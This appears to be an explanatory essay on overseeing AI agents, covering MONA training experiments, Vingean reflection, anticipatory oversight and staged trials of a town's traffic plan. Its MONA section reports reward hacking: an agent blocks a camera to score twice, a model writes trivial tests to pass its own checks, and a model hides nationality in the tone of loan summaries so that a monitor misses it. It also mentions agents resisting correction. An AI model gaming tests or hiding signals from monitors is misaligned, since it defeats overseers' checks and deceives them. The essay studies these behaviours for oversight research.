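In the simplest of three tests, an agent on a small grid has to push a block into a hole. It earns 1 point per block and loses 0.01 per move, and a camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. The grid has two blocks, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view and then pushing both in. A proper solution of 5 moves would earn 0.95 points and a trick of 20 moves would earn 1.80, so ordinary training teaches the trick. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and earns no approval, and the agent gets no credit at that point for the second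 block. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn the trick.

The other experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the training score was lower and the programs were better.

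In the last test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it called the same finances a reason for caution. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

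This protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as *A*ₜ, the hidden signals returned. Using a prediction market's forecast could have the same effect. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

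MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answers without computing them. The agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is useful. Overseers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to find with it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which could do only limited harm.

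Whether to allow such plans depends on the same comparison of harm and benefit as for single actions. In a game where a good move gains as much as a bad one loses, allowing them does more good than harm on average if more than 50% are good. If a bad plan does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good, more than 95% have to be good. The overseer can only guess the true share, but the comparison explains why caution that would be foolish in Go is sensible for a town.

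### Judging aims and limits instead of steps

People sometimes have good reason to trust a system whose steps they can't foresee. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, and could conclude from this that it was trying to win and reasoning well about how to do so.

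*Vingean reflection* is abstract reasoning about a system whose exact actions are unpredictable. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on AI agents that design smarter successors. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. The usual theory of rational choice is little help because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

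Fallenstein and Soares review agents that rely on formal proofs. An agent that lets its successor do anything the successor can prove safe has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from justifying this belief, because no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. Trusting without proof causes a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that put off a task forever because they are always confident they will do it later. Researchers have partly solved these problems, but only for narrow kinds of agent.

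Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* applies a similar idea to self-modifying programs, which would have to supply a proof with every change. This suits properties that people can state exactly, but not goals such as a well-run town, which nobody can define exactly.

Baum and colleagues offer an informal version for everyday work, which they call *anticipatory oversight*. Before the agent starts, the overseer writes down four things:

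- what the agent should achieve, such as prompt replies to routine messages
- what it may not do, such as sending out unpublished manuscripts
- what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the leader's duty to students
- when it should hand a decision back, for example if refusals start to fall mostly on one group

The overseer can test a draft of these instructions in a simulation or on an isolated copy, then look for patterns in what the agent did and revise the draft. The research leader might realise how much supervision matters to them only after reading a week's refusals, and could then write that down.

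The account is philosophical and reports no experiment. One weakness is that the overseer has to think of the right considerations or recognise their absence afterwards. Baum and colleagues add that the technology may not turn the instructions into something the agent can follow, the agent may ignore them, or the overseer may not read the record properly. They also warn of an *illusion of control*, in which documents and scheduled reviews satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. They conclude that use of a high-risk system should wait until an overseer can meet the conditions.

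Deep Blue was a favourable case because winning at chess fully described what its programmers wanted, and they had written the search procedure themselves. But a goal like "less traffic" leaves out most of what a town's residents care about, and a council can't read a modern AI system's aims from its code.

### Trying the plan in stages

Hubinger, who proposed market making, compares scalable oversight with science, which has often discovered truths that nobody knew. Hubinger credits experiments and practical results for this, along with markets where people bet on their beliefs, and people who work on a problem in good faith and share what they learn. Hubinger gives peer review less credit because whole fields have used it and still accepted results that later failed to replicate.

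Much of this judgment depends on outcomes. A market can reward a good forecast early, but only because traders expect something to settle the question later. Good faith doesn't depend on outcomes in the same way, but an overseer can't assume that an AI system is acting in good faith. Hubinger acknowledges that some fields advance without new experiments. One reader asked how the comparison would apply to philosophy, where neither experiments nor markets seem to settle questions.

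Carrying out a plan in stages gives the overseer some outcomes before they commit to all of it. This can still take a lot of time. The 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours, while reviewing a finished paper took less than an hour. The overseer also has to record predictions before each stage, along with the results that would end the trial. Otherwise the system's supporters could describe almost any result as a success. Si and colleagues had publicly registered a hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution, so they had to report that the evidence was too weak to confirm it, even though their result about falling scores was strong.

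Suppose the AI system predicts that the first stage of the town's plan will cut traffic by *a* = 6%, and the council's engineer predicts *b* = 1%. The measurement has a standard error of *s* = 2 points and shows a fall of *x* = 5%. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, this result favours the system's prediction over the engineer's by a factor of

exp(((*x* − *b*)² − (*x* − *a*)²) / (2*s*²)) = exp(15/8) = 6.5.

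If the council had thought there was a 20% chance that the system was right and the engineer wrong, it should now put that chance at 62%. A vague prediction that traffic "will improve" would not have raised that estimate, because the engineer expected an improvement too.

A small trial can mislead when a plan works only on a large scale. If the plan works only when at least eight of the town's 12 largest employers take part, a trial with two might show no benefit even though the plan is good. A short trial can also miss a rare harm. If the plan would cause a serious accident once every ten years on average, there is only about a 10% chance of an accident during a one-year trial, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety. A one-year trial also would not reveal harm that builds up for five years before anyone notices.

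Stopping a staged trial helps only if the town can go back to how things were, so staging offers no protection if the first stage does damage that can't be undone. Farquhar and colleagues expect that, as AI systems become more capable, people will miss some reward hacking and be unable to correct some of what they detect, perhaps because the agents spread too widely or resist correction.

### The town's plan under all three responses

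Suppose the council has written two limits: no bus route may lose service, and no employer may be forced to change its hours. The table shows each response applied to the four steps.

| Step | Can the council see why it helps? | Is it within the limits? | Can the town undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New counters | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the old ones stay |
| Odd traffic-light timings | No | Yes | Yes, overnight |
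| Staggered hours | Yes | Yes, if employers agree | Partly |
| Sale of buses | Yes | No | Only at great expense |

A council that approves only steps it understands rejects the new timings. This prevents the false fall in recorded traffic, because the new counters are misleading only if drivers move to the side streets. But the council would also reject the timings if they were good for reasons it couldn't see, as move 37 was. Training the system with MONA would help earlier, because the system would have had no incentive to choose counters that made a later step look good.

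The limits prevent the sale of the buses but allow the counters and the timings, because nobody wrote anything about side streets. A better aim would be less traffic on all streets, measured by instruments that the system didn't choose. The council might not think of this until it had seen a suspicious result. The limits also don't cover the evening sports clubs, which could lose their coaches when working hours change. The council might discover that in a review after the first few months and could then add a limit before more employers joined.

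The timings are well suited to a trial because the town can test them for a week and restore the old ones overnight. If good timings bring a benefit of 5 and a bad week does 0.5 of harm, the trial is worthwhile when the chance that they are good exceeds 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%, even though the council doesn't understand them.

However, the trial needs independent measurements. If it relied only on the new counters, it would confirm the system's prediction and make the false result more convincing. The council should keep the old counters on the side streets and have somebody else read them. It should also avoid training the system on the trial's results, because that would make approval depend on outcomes again and reward any trick that improved the readings.

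Staggered hours are harder to test because a trial needs at least eight employers, which would make it almost as large as the plan itself. The council could still make the trial shorter, with one-year agreements instead of a ten-year commitment. Some disruption would remain if the trial stopped, since families would have rearranged their childcare and some employees might have changed jobs.

The council could put the spare buses in storage for two years instead of selling them. That would cost money, but the town could restore the service if the rush hour returned. It wouldn't protect the town from a problem that took five years to develop, such as employers leaving because their suppliers kept different hours. By then the council might have seen two good years and sold the buses.
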